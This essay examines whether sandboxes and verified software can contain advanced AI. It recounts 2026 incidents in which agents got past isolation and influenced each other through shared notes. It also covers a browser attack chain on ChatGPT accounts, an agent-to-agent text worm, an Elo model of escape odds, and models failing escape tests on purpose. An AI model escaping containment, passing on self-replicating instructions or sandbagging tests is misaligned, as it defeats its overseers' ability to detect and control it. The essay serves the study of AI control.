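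Every update to a program can also add new flaws, and some weaknesses appear only when components are combined. In October 2026 Willison described how the firm Parameter Labs had found a way to take over ChatGPT accounts from inside a sandboxed web page. The attack combined a mathematical keyboard that accepted messages from the sandboxed page, a rule that allowed scripts from YouTube, and a YouTube service that could send back an attacker's code. A system with 200 components has more than 1.3 million combinations of three, which is too many to review by hand, and a more capable attacker may search them better than the defenders' models can.

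### Software with a mathematical proof

A proof could remove this contest for part of the system. The best-known example is the proof for seL4, a minimal kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced a computer-checked proof that the code does what its specification describes. Later proofs showed that, if the system is configured correctly, a program can't read or change another program's memory without permission.

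A proof that a barrier is secure covers every possible attacker, while testing shows only that the attackers who tried it did not get through. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, a superintelligence would do no better against the seL4 microkernel, which has such a proof, than an unskilled human would. Proofs of this kind are the best answer to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system can always find a way out.

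However, the proofs of seL4 assume that the hardware works as its manual describes. In 2018, researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack on ordinary processors. Processors save time by carrying out some instructions before determining whether the results are needed, and the attacks used traces of that work to read protected data. The proofs don't cover leaks of this kind, and they require special treatment for devices that access memory directly, such as graphics chips.

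The specification and the configuration can also be wrong. If an operator allows a sandbox to contact a shared service, a verified kernel will correctly deliver the messages. A verified kernel would not have fixed the service through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet. To prove the whole container safe, engineers would have to specify and verify every service the sandbox can reach, and they would still need a good definition of "safe".

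The other obstacle has been the amount of work a proof takes. The seL4 proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C, and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. At the same ratio, a proof of the Linux kernel, which has more than 30 million lines of code, would need about 700 million lines.

AI has almost certainly made the proofs easier to write. But its most striking results have come in mathematics, where people usually agree beforehand on what to prove. People still have to work out what to prove about a container. It is also unclear how much easier it has become to build a complete verified system. OpenAI's rebuilt environment of October 2026 still relied on conventional isolation, even though its own models had gotten past such isolation before, which suggests that verified replacements were not yet practical at that scale.

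### The 2026 dispute about sandboxing

The breaches of 2026 revived the question in a more practical form. Many security specialists blamed careless engineering. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted by Willison, thought an open-weight model from 2025 could have made a similar escape in most networks. He thought people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Green (2026) provides support for this view in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, reporting that when OpenAI rebuilt its compromised service in early July, it left unpatched a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

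Other specialists think that ordinary products are no longer enough, even when used competently. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorsed Dinaburg's conclusion about virtual machines, writing "It won't work". Dinaburg observed that even a harmless feature such as a display gives an agent more code to attack. His experiment is evidence against standard virtual machines, but weaker evidence against a stripped-down machine behind separate network controls.

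Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position between the security and AI safety communities. They agree that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but deny that 30-year-old security practice will be enough for future agents. They expect extra spending on control to do more good than extra spending on alignment, and are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capabilities if companies invest in it. They admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Their optimism depends on companies changing their habits, which so far has mostly happened after embarrassing incidents.

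Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes a problem that stronger sandboxes would not solve. OpenAI's agents influenced one another from separate sandboxes by leaving notes in a shared store of software. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green asks readers to imagine email, Slack or shared documents in place of that store, and people's personal AI assistants in place of the test agents. A worm could then spread from agent to agent as text without breaching any sandbox, because each agent would only read and send messages that its owner allowed. Green notes that OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on such self-replicating instructions, although nobody has yet seen such a worm in the wild.

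An agent can also misuse a connection it is supposed to have. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, describes a gym's agent whose permissions specified which booking service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. A sandbox determines what an agent can reach, but somebody also has to decide what the agent may do there and on whose behalf. These decisions matter more as agents get more access. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* that Claude was now routinely given enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected a year earlier. Anthropic says that failures have become less likely but that the potential damage keeps growing. If the chance of a failure halves while the potential damage triples, the expected harm rises by half.

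Verma (2026) made a related argument in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written in December for the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. The laboratories quickly locked their systems down after the summer's incidents, but she argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do, and that people can neither contain nor control what they can't see. If nobody monitors a barrier, an agent can try to get past it any number of times. Anthropic's experience supports her point about detection, since its logs held evidence of break-ins for months before anyone looked.

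Whiteley (2026) argues in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the trouble arises because buyers and developers can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, similarly called for systems with "limits we can test", according to Sabin (2026) in *Forget the sandbox*. Testable limits may be the most useful demand in the dispute, because the participants mostly disagree about how much a barrier can withstand, and developers can measure that.

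### How large a gap could a container hold?

A middle position is that containment can work on a system more capable than its operators, up to some limit, and that the time gained can be used to work on alignment. Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, sees a role for both blocking an AI system's routes to power and making good behaviour more attractive to it. He says the main difficulty with blocking is "superhuman strategies", plans that humans could not have come up with and so may not think to block.

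Chess offers a way to picture the limit. A grandmaster will nearly always beat a club player in an even game, but may lose after giving up a queen at the start. A container likewise imposes a handicap on the system inside it. Chess players measure ability with Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%. If the attacker's lead over the defenders is d and the container's handicap is worth h points, the attacker's chance of success is

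P = 1 / (1 + 10^((h − d)/400))

The table uses an invented handicap of 800 points.

| Attacker's lead over the defenders | Chance of escape in one serious attempt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 50% |
| 1,200 | 91% |

The same container looks strong in the first row and hopeless in the last. It also gives defenders a definite amount of time. Suppose attackers and defenders start with equal ratings, and each year's models add 400 points to the attackers' rating. If the defenders don't improve, the attackers' lead reaches 800 points in two years. If the defenders use AI to gain 300 points a year, the lead takes eight years to reach 800.

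A laboratory could estimate a real container's handicap by freezing its design and attacking it with a series of models, from weak to strong, giving each the same time and information. The results would show how quickly the chance of escape rises with ability. The laboratory could also attack the barriers it used a year ago with today's best model, to learn how many generations a design usually lasts. If models only slightly better than the defenders' own escaped, that would mean the safe gap is small.

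Such measurements become unreliable for systems more capable than the strongest attacker available. Abilities may not all improve together, so a system with ordinary programming skill could still discover a new kind of hardware signal. The curve could then rise suddenly where earlier results suggested a gentle slope. A cautious laboratory would trust a container only against systems about as capable as those that have tried hard to escape and failed, and would test it again before running anything clearly stronger. Even this would require better measurements of ability than METR could make for Mythos 5.

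A model might also fail an escape test on purpose. If it had a goal of its own, it would have a reason to do so, since failing would persuade its developers to rely on the container. Testers can check for this by planting flaws of known difficulty among the container's real ones. If the model overlooks the planted flaws but easily finds similar ones in other software, its failure to escape is poor evidence that the container is secure.
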